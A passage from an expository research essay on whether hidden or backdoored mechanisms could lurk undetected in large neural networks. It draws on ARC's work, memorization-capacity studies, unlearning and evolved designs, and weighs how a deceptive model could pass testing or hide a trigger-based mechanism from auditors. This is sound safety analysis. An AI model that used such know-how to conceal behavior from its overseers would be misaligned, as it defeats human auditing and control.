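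With the corrections, each additional order divides the mean squared error by roughly the width $n$ and multiplies the computation by about the same factor. Sampling improves at the same rate, since $n$ times as many samples reduce the error $n$-fold, but it has a larger error for the same amount of computation. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It often took longer to run because the code isn't optimized.

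The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final step to register only values above 3, then estimated how often such values occurred. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is almost useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that.

These results show that random weights are readable in some respects. This is consistent with the hidden backdoors, because an average over normal inputs carries almost no information about one secret direction. Under the hardness assumption, an efficient estimator can't be noticeably less accurate for tampered Fourier features than for honest ones, because its errors would reveal the tampering. So whether weights count as readable depends on the question a reader wants to answer.

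Depth is the main unsolved difficulty. The method's advantage over sampling was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. It is an open problem whether any weight-based method can match sampling when depth grows along with width, or when the network is narrow and the target error keeps shrinking.

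The theorems also require independent weights in every layer. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at each step, which makes it equivalent to a deep network with identical layers. It is therefore deep and also violates the independence requirement. Trained networks violate it too, because training makes weights depend on each other. ARC expects estimates for trained networks to need extra information from the training process.

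## Memorized knowledge as a place where behavior could hide

Much of the information that training adds to a large language model's weights is arbitrary, like the random numbers they started from. No rule gives the year a particular university was founded, so a model that can produce the year must have stored it. A language model contains an enormous number of facts that can't be compressed much further, even if training is a search for compact solutions, as the argument from simplicity bias assumes. A hidden mechanism could be small compared with all these facts together.

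### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this storage with invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these details into English sentences. Because the details were random, a model could learn them only by memorizing them. Apart from the name, the details come to about 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people, each name adds another 4 bits, for a total of about 516 million bits.

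A theorem gives the minimum number of bits a model's weights must contain, based on the model's remaining errors on the names and details. For models of 1 million to 500 million weights, the highest minimum was consistently a little over 2 bits per weight, and no model exceeded 2.3. Storing the details of the 10 million people therefore takes roughly 258 million weights. Reaching this limit took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

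Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on pure noise instead. Each training sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They measured memorization as the number of bits that having the trained model saved in describing the dataset. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 35,700 sequences. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per weight.

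The most recent measurement, from October 2026, is closer to the lower figure. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a random dataset, tuning the training settings extensively for each one. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each with one of 16,640 possible answers, for a total of about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had about 321,000 weights, which works out to 2.2 bits per weight. Across the six largest datasets, the figure ranged from 2.04 to 2.19. The studies used different data, and Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge.

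These were small models trained on artificial data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 public models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on obscure facts such as the founding years of institutions. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Newer models were not measurably better at this than older models of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not facts. The test doesn't measure bits per weight, but it supports the view that large models use much of their extra size to store more facts.

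### One part in two million

At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can hold 2 trillion bits. A hidden mechanism of a million bits would take up

$$\frac{10^6}{2 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

of this capacity. At 3.6 bits per weight, its share would be one part in 3.6 million. Even the narrow range found by Basareh and colleagues, 2.04 to 2.19, corresponds to an uncertainty of 150 billion bits in a model of this size, or 150,000 such mechanisms. An estimate of the model's total complexity therefore can't rule out a hidden mechanism.

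A million bits is 125 kilobytes. That is enough for a cipher, a key and a good deal of other code, but far too little for a program obfuscated by current iO methods, which can take up 50 gigabytes for a 4-bit circuit.

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, of which at most about 4 hold retrievable information, and gradient descent seems unable to make much use of the rest. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits lost practically no knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Someone who edits the weights directly could hide data in the finest digits, but an auditor could erase it by rounding to 8 bits.

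### Whether every stored bit has to pay

Memorized bits, however, are in the weights because they lower the loss. A hidden mechanism would also have to lower the loss, or depend on weights that do.

Storing a random fact of $b$ bits reduces the loss by about $b$ bits each time the fact comes up. If it comes up once in a billion tokens, each stored bit reduces the average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. To compete with such facts for space, a million-bit mechanism would have to reduce the average loss over all the training data by a thousandth of a bit per token, but a mechanism that stays inactive throughout training doesn't reduce it at all.

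*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that models leave out information that lowers the loss too little for the space it takes. The researchers mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million weights. When biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less, the model learned almost none of them. Above 30%, it learned more and more. At 20%, accuracy was still close to zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, though by Allen-Zhu and Li's figures the biographies would have taken up only about an eighth of the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, in which the model fills its limited space with whatever lowers the loss most per bit, in this case web text.

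This competition matters only if space is short, as it usually is in large language models. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text.

Training does not use a model's capacity perfectly, however. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token adds no capacity, so the models must have been using their capacity inefficiently without it. Some useless structure could survive this inefficiency, but inefficiency alone doesn't explain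 how a precise million-bit mechanism would form.

The other possibility is that a hidden mechanism shares weights with something useful, and training preserves those weights because the useful part relies on them. How easily this could happen depends on how separately a network stores what it has learned, and facts are the best-studied case.

### Where facts are stored

A transformer can store facts in several parts of the network. Earlier research traced many facts to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feedforward layers, the models still stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too. In the experiments by Basareh and colleagues, up to 99% of the weights were in the table that assigns a list of numbers to each entity.

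In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated memorized text from other abilities without locating any particular passage. They split weight matrices into components and ranked the components by how sharply the average loss over many texts rises when each one is changed. Components used for many texts rank high, while a component used for only one memorized passage ranks low because changing it hardly affects the average, even though it may be essential for that passage.

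The researchers deleted low-ranking components from three layers of a model with 7 billion weights. It had recited 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and afterward it recited 3.4%. The other effects ranged widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
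| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model's recall fell most for rare facts. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its recall of the most common kinds of facts hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

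This is encouraging for an auditor worried about a separate mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger. Such a mechanism would hardly affect the loss on ordinary text, so its components should rank near the bottom and the edit would tend to delete them. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this on backdoors, and the edit also damages arithmetic and factual recall. The edit would not help against the backdoor in ARC's theorem, because the same obfuscated code handles every input, leaving no separate component to delete.

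### Whether facts can be removed

Unlearning methods train a model further to make it forget chosen facts, but they often damage its knowledge of other facts too. *UIPE* (2025) found that unlearning one set of facts also made a model worse at related facts that the training never targeted. It attributes this to overlapping gradients, because a weight change that erases one fact also weakens the model's knowledge of related ones.

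*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts better, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten, the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of topic and model. The best-connected facts were now the least likely to survive, probably because they shared weights with many other facts being unlearned. If a hidden mechanism were connected to useful knowledge in this way, removing it would harm performance, so ordinary training would tend to preserve it.

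A fact can also disappear from a model's answers but remain in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) checks for this by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. One person's randomly chosen birthday gives no clue to another's, so any birthday that comes back must still have been in the weights. For birthdays the researchers had added by fine-tuning, recovery was high after one unlearning method and below 35% after two others.

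*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that further training, even on unrelated clauses, could restore logical clauses erased from a network. The weights consistently moved back along the direction of the erasure, so random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

Facts from a model's original training are harder to remove than facts added later. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, facts added by fine-tuning were lost much faster under unlearning, and suggested that they are less entangled with the rest of the model's knowledge. If a method removes a behavior that researchers have just inserted, that is therefore weak evidence that it would remove one that developed during the original training.

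Knowledge is easier to remove if developers plan for it from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for material they wanted to delete later. Examples labeled as that material could change only the reserved weights, and examples labeled as safe trained the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

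They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Retraining it to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. A model trained without text on biology and neighboring subjects also needed 92 million. In a smaller experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, unlabeled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights, so the method tolerates many labeling mistakes.

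Still, someone has to know in advance what kind of material to isolate, and nobody could label examples of a mechanism they didn't know about. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this separation. The evidence from unlearning weakens the reply that every bit must help lower the training loss, because weights that lower it by doing one thing can also support another. It does not show that training builds useless mechanisms on top of useful ones.

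### Which facts an explanation can take for granted

Memorized facts are also a problem for ARC's hope of explaining networks by algorithm. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full reason lies in American political history, which is not in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact, which ARC calls an empirical regularity.

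David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considered this the most serious obstacle to finding such explanations. If researchers let an explanation include some regularities without further analysis, they need a reason to exclude "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to." That statement also fits every observation, and a deceptive model could satisfy it throughout testing.

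Demanding an explanation for everything would cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation might use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it found anything relevant to deception, even though the theory played no part in the model's behavior. Matolcsi saw no good way to direct the search toward what mattered.

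Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC had previously expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts too, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Christiano acknowledged that this was worrying, because the model's honesty might then be treated as a brute fact too. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept only facts about data from the outside world as brute facts. For a chess program facing a known opponent, the explanation should predict, more accurately than playing out games would, how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning.

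Among those, Christiano prefers the simplest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 33 bits to specify that one token follows another. Christiano considers the claim "the model behaves nicely" much more complicated, about as complicated as the model itself, because "the model" stands for a trillion weights. The training data could in principle have come from a process that discarded every sample on which this model would misbehave, but no reasonable learner would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

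This is a good answer to Matolcsi's example, but it doesn't by itself exclude a small hidden mechanism. Christiano expects the accepted facts to form a giant collection, and a million-bit mechanism could enter it as some 30,000 separate rules of 33 bits, each as simple as the rule that "Obama" follows "Barack." The requirement that brute facts describe the data should keep these rules out. A rule about what the model does on a trigger that never occurs in the data would not help predict the data, so the explanation would have to derive the behavior from the weights. The answer therefore depends on separating facts about the data from the model's computation, which Christiano says still needs real work.

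The separation is hardest for models that act in the world. If a model uses a calculator or searches the internet, an explanation of its success must include facts about those tools. Christiano proposes learning such facts by prediction, much as the model does, and accepts that someone must still decide which facts about the outside world to include. In the earlier discussion, another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

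Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to argue the point. ARC hasn't yet tested Christiano's answer. Christiano expects a test to be quick once ARC can explain networks whose tasks involve no outside data, but ARC can't yet fully explain one such network, the 432-weight AlgZoo network.

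## Unreadable designs produced by evolution and evolutionary search

Gradient descent, natural selection and evolutionary algorithms can all produce working systems that nobody designed. Evolutionary algorithms imitate natural selection by making random changes to candidate designs and keeping the ones that score best. If cryptographic obfuscation rarely arises without a deliberate designer, it should be missing from the systems that natural selection and evolutionary algorithms have produced, even those that people find very hard to understand.

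### Thompson's circuit

The most famous unreadable design from an evolutionary algorithm is a 1996 circuit that tells two tones apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved it on the XC6216, a field-programmable gate array, which is a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change. The chip has 64 by 64 cells, each connected to its four neighbors, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell computed and where its signals went.

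The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, where the tones were square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

Evolution started from 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best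 circuit mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 3,500, the behavior looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson analyzed the best circuit of generation 5,000.

Thompson traced every path that led to the output and found that about half of the cells and wires weren't on any of them. He then had a program clamp cells to a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and leave each clamp in place if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no path to the output, yet clamping one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

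The circuit also depended on temperature and its position on the chip, though less than later accounts suggest. In Thompson's tests, it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and made brief errors at 23.5 and 43 °C. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes it as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another member of the final population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

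Thompson and a colleague later worked out most of the mechanism. The circuit has three parts when drawn as ordinary logic gates. Whenever the input is high, two of them stop changing within 20 nanoseconds and the third holds the output steady. The output changes only after the input falls, and within 200 nanoseconds it has the right value for how long the input was high. Yet power measurements and probes detected no activity while the input was high, so it was unclear how the circuit stored that duration.

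Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behavior. The best clue to how it worked came from its evolutionary history. The first ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, the pulse leaves the first part in a starting state that varies slightly with the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn the resulting oscillation into a steady output. The apparently disconnected cells lie along the paths of these signals, where interfering with them upsets delicate time delays. The researchers never identified the physical quantity that stores the pulse length, although one guess was a charge that slowly builds up or leaks away.

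This incomplete explanation was still enough to show that the circuit is very unlikely to work for months and then drift into some other behavior, because every pulse resets it to a fixed logical state. An auditor may likewise be able to rule out a particular failure without understanding everything else.

Research of this kind stalled when the manufacturer discontinued the chip and the industry began encrypting the files that configure such chips. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) revived it on a modern chip whose file format others had reverse-engineered. The same handmade oscillator ran at 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz across four nominally identical chips, so the configuration file does not fully determine what a circuit does. Much of the mystery in Thompson's circuit came from physics that was not in the 1,800 bits. Neural networks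 on digital hardware have no counterpart to this kind of mystery, because their weights and code determine their outputs, apart from rounding.

### Programs that grow without improving

Programs evolved in software can't exploit stray electrical effects, but they do get cluttered. Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree, with an operation at each branching point and a variable or a number at each leaf. Crossover swaps branches between two parent programs, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. The programs tend to bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines, following Poli and colleagues, as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon ran two benchmarks for up to 600 generations and found that on continuous problems, program size eventually grew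 with the square of the number of generations.

These programs grow even though they aren't rewarded for size. Langdon and Poli (1997) argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that once a search stops finding improvements, it mostly finds new programs that are exactly as good as the old ones, and most of those are longer. For example, a program that returns $x$ can also be written as $x + 0 \cdot T$, where $T$ is any other tree. With four kinds of operation and ten possible leaves, there are 400 trees with one operation and 43 billion with five. Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection for performance, and concluded that selection caused the growth.

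Another theory is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose only 20 of a program's nodes affect its output. If the program has 40 nodes, a change at a random node alters useful code half the time, but if it has 400 nodes, only 5% of the time. Most changes to useful code do harm, so the descendants of a padded program are more likely to survive. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) found that trees grew larger when mutation was more frequent, and interpreted this as a protective response. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested the protection theory and found it incomplete, attributing bloat mainly to how fitness is distributed among the possible programs.

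*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) reviews several more theories about crossover. According to one, inactive code tends to sit in small branches near the bottom of a tree. If crossover replaces such a branch with a larger one, the offspring performs as well as its parent but is bigger. According to another, crossover alone doesn't change the average program size, but selection then eliminates programs that are too small to solve the problem.

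The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from each program's score, such as one proportional to its number of nodes, or to prefer the shorter of two equally good programs. In the experiments of *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, such methods made the best programs significantly smaller on every dataset. But *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) shows that preferring shorter programs can also block progress. In the problem it analyzes, a variable raises the score only once the program contains $c$ more plain copies of it than negated ones. If $c$ is 5, the first four copies add nothing. They can accumulate by chance until a fifth raises the score, but a preference for shorter programs keeps removing them. A half-built cipher in a neural network would also bring no benefit until it was complete,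 and weight decay would tend to remove it.

Bloat undermines the step from premise 3, that nothing in ordinary training rewards obfuscated structure, to the conclusion that such structure would rarely arise. Genetic programming doesn't reward size either, yet most of a program can end up being useless code. This code accumulates because almost any filler will do. A cipher works only if its parts fit together exactly, so the same reasoning doesn't make ciphers likely.

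Filler is also fairly easy to remove. Banzhaf and Bakurov record what every branch of a tree outputs on the training data, then replace large branches with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. This made the trees two to three times smaller without changing their behavior on those data. Allowing small differences in output made them 10 to 20 times smaller, but also made the best programs somewhat less accurate. Since the method only compares outputs on the training data, it would also remove code that responds to a rare trigger. The simplified program would no longer respond to the trigger, so anyone who read it to understand the original would miss that behavior.

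The counting argument that explains bloat can also explain a bias toward simple behavior. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) studies programs written as short lists of instructions, with about 200 options for each instruction. If a behavior needs only two instructions and four more are free, there are up to $200^4$, or 1.6 billion, ways to fill them. If only one is free, there are at most 200. Simple behaviors therefore turn up most often, and nearly all the programs that produce them are full of irrelevant instructions.

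The working part of an evolved design can nevertheless be small. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017) evolved digital circuits with 400 gates, of which only about 10% contributed to the output. The working part grew while performance was improving and shrank after performance levelled off. Thompson suggests that his circuit may have a small core of 32 cells because evolution can favor designs that most mutations don't harm. A Bayesian learner similarly prefers weight settings that tolerate small changes.

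### Genes without a known function

In 2016 Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome smaller than that of any known natural organism able to reproduce on its own. To find out how much of a genome is necessary, they had stripped a natural one of nearly every gene the cell could lose without dying or growing too slowly. Of the 473 genes left, 149 had no known specific function. The researchers could name a general type, such as a transporter, for 84 of these, but not for the other 65. At 2 bits for each of its 531,000 base pairs, the genome contains about a million bits, no more than the hypothetical mechanism that could go unnoticed among a large model's memorized facts.

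Ordinary laboratory work has since reduced the number of unexplained genes. In 2019 Breuer and colleagues studied JCVI-syn3A, a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0, by combining a model of its metabolism with experiments that disrupted genes one at a time. About 90 genes of unclear function remained, 30 of them essential. JCVI-syn3.0 divides into cells of wildly different shapes and sizes, and in 2021 Pelletier and colleagues found that putting back seven genes made division normal. Several of the seven had no known function, so an experiment can show what a gene is needed for before anyone knows how it works.

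Biologists disagree even about how much of the human genome is functional. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite estimates that 97 to 99% of it doesn't code for proteins. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of the genome, assigned a biochemical function to 80% of it. Critics such as Dan Graur replied that this counted any chemical activity, whether or not it benefits the organism. In 2014 Rands and colleagues looked instead for sequences in which natural selection has removed mutations, and estimated that they make up 8.2% of the genome. Much of the disagreement comes from these different definitions of "functional".

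Simulated evolution can produce organisms with unnecessary parts. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* simulated the evolution of organisms with genes and enzymes, and many ended up with nonessential genes and needlessly complicated control circuits. In a real organism, such features might have an undiscovered benefit, but the researchers could rule that out because they had set the selection criteria themselves. Some non-coding DNA is certainly useful, including sequences that switch genes on and off. But the simulation shows the weakness of Banzhaf and Bakurov's general argument that non-coding DNA must be useful because maintaining it takes energy and selection would otherwise have eliminated it.

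### Simple and symmetric forms

Evolution also produces many orderly designs. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) argues that mutations produce simple forms more often than complex ones, before selection acts. It uses the same bound on $P(f)$ that researchers have applied to neural networks with random weights.

Their clearest test uses square tiles that stick together along matching edges. A genome specifies up to 16 types of tile, which assemble into a shape. The simulations gave the highest score to any shape made of 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them, just over one in a million, have the fourfold rotational symmetry of a square or pinwheel, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. A symmetric shape repeats the same few edges, so it needs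 fewer instructions, and more genomes produce it.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 protein complexes (clusters of proteins bound together) and found that the most common arrangements of six proteins were highly symmetric and needed few kinds of binding surface. RNA strands of 30 bases can fold in about 3 million ways, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of these, mostly simple ones. How often each fold appeared in the database could be predicted fairly well from how often it appeared among random sequences. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable parameters, the natural behavior was both the simplest they found and the most likely to arise by chance.

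Johnston and colleagues expect the bias toward simplicity to be weak for traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports that the bias appears in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins drew by computer to illustrate evolution, but that clear evidence will be harder to obtain for the development of real organisms.

All these measurements describe the finished shape, fold or curve, not how tidily the genome encodes it. In the genomes that produce the simplest tile shapes, most of the tile types can be anything without changing the shape. To measure a shape's complexity, the researchers had to find the shortest set of instructions for it and remove redundant information. Their result is therefore evidence for premise 1, in a system quite unlike a neural network.

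*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) proves that if a problem can be stated briefly, its best solutions have low description length, though these solutions could in principle still look pseudorandom. According to the paper, this is unlikely for typical problems in physics, because the quantities that physical systems minimize rarely allow arbitrary computation. This argument applies less strongly to neural networks, which can carry out fairly general computations.

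### When evolution produces modules

Organisms are often modular. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* points out that parts of proteins keep working when fused to other proteins, and that altering certain genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. By contrast, the post describes the designs that genetic algorithms produce as a mess. Thompson's circuit, which is full of feedback loops, is a good example.

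In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that changing goals could explain modularity. In one of their simulations, a circuit with four inputs had to compute $(x \oplus y) \wedge (z \oplus w)$, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two" and $\wedge$ means "and". When this goal stayed fixed, evolution produced circuits without clear modules. When it alternated every 20 generations with a goal that had "or" in place of "and", evolution produced circuits with separate modules for $x \oplus y$ and $z \oplus w$, so only the connection between the modules had to change when the goal did. The changing goals seemed to lead the population to a region of the space of circuits where good solutions to both goals lie close together.

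Modularity disappears again if nothing maintains it. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that under a fixed goal, even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that blur its modules if those connections improve performance. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect of changing goals in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and found a mechanism by which such goals can greatly speed up evolution.

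This is a less certain explanation for modularity in nature. Parter and colleagues reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* disputes the link. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modularity can evolve without changing goals. If one genome must produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, modules prevent a new pattern from disrupting the old ones.

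Language models are trained on many tasks that share subproblems, which might encourage modules in a similar way. But training combines these tasks into a single loss that stays largely the same, so the goal is closer to what Kashtan and Alon call fixed. The simulations of evolution don't show which effect is stronger.

### How far the analogy extends to gradient descent

Evolved designs are often opaque at first, but researchers have come to understand them through patient work, such as clamping cells in Thompson's circuit, knocking out genes, and pruning branches from bloated programs. The puzzles that remain have ordinary explanations, such as unmodeled physics or too many parts for the effort spent so far. No known case requires a cryptographic assumption to explain why it is hard to understand.

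Knockout experiments disable parts of a design and observe what changes. This is an efficient procedure, so any organization it reveals was not cryptographically hidden. The same is true of the organization found in the reverse-engineered networks.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence, partly because people mostly publish the puzzles they have solved. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved, and a system that nobody could explain would make a poor story. Natural genomes are also too small to contain a program obfuscated by present methods. The human genome's 3 billion base pairs hold about 775 megabytes, less than a sixtieth of the 50-gigabyte file for one obfuscated 4-bit circuit. By contrast, a neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

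Gradient descent also works differently from evolution. Langdon and Poli's explanation of bloat requires programs that can grow, but a neural network normally has a fixed number of weights. Evolution changes a few parts at random, and selection depends only on whether the whole design got better or worse. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, so it can coordinate millions of weights in ways that random mutation could not. That coordination could make its solutions more entangled, as in the skull-drawing network that Kumar and colleagues examined.

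Gradient descent, however, is guided only by how small changes in the weights affect the loss. Evolution also benefits from gradual improvement, and Thompson's early attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output voltage was above a threshold. But evolution can also accumulate changes through drift that have no effect until the last one is in place. Gradient descent has no direction to follow when small changes don't affect the loss, so it is even less likely than evolution to produce cryptographic components, which are useless until complete.

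The history of a training run is also far easier to preserve than that of a species. Nearly all the ancestors of living organisms are gone, while a developer can save the random seed, the data and every intermediate set of weights. Thompson got his best clue to how his circuit worked from a single early ancestor, and ARC hopes a complete record could help much more in understanding a neural network.

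## Whether the training history can explain the finished network

Cryptographic obfuscation hides a program's workings from readers who have only the finished code. Anyone who watched the obfuscator run would know the original program and the random bits used to scramble it. ARC hopes that the record of a training run can reveal a neural network's workings in the same way. It conjectures that whenever an optimization process builds structure into a network, a mechanistic explanation of that structure exists, and finding it takes about as much computation as the optimization did, or less. If so, a developer with the full record of training could explain even a network whose finished weights no efficient reader could understand.

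### Searching for the explanation alongside the network

Christiano set out the original argument in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* The argument assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores explanations. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, much like finding the network. If the explanation never needs more parameters than the network, and a developer could find the network by trying random weights, then trying random explanations would take no longer.

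Real training proceeds in steps, so the argument must too. A simple training method could try random changes to the weights and keep one that lowers the loss. If one change in a thousand works, each step selects about 10 bits. Someone who had a good explanation of the network before the step must then update it. If the update also takes about 10 bits, a thousand tries should be enough to find it. After a million such steps, training has selected 10 million bits. A researcher who starts from the finished network might have to find all of them at once, without the intermediate networks as a guide. Christiano thought that if the argument held for this kind of search, it would very plausibly hold for gradient descent too, but did not work out that case.

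The assumption about size is too optimistic, as Christiano showed with the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. About 200 bits are enough to specify these rules. But some regularity on the grid may be caused by a moving pattern, such as the five-cell glider, which shifts diagonally by one cell every four steps. Such a pattern could occupy 250 cells, and it would then take more bits to describe than the rules.

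A long explanation can still take little computation to find. Gliders can cause a noticeable regularity on a random starting grid only if they appear often. Suppose one appears for every 10,000 random cells, and the model simulates a million cells. Searching about 10,000 random cells will typically find a glider, using a small fraction of the computation needed to run the model. Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model, however long the explanation is.

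The explanations also have to distinguish between different causes of the same behavior. One of ARC's test problems comes from number theory. If $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. This gives a test for primes, but 561 passes it for every $a$ that shares no factor with it, even though 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. A stronger test uses the fact that, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 have a square equal to 1. Since $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, 67 also squares to 1 modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime. ARC wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn the weaker test into the stronger one. Christiano wrote at the time that there was neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

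### Why a coincidence should have a reason

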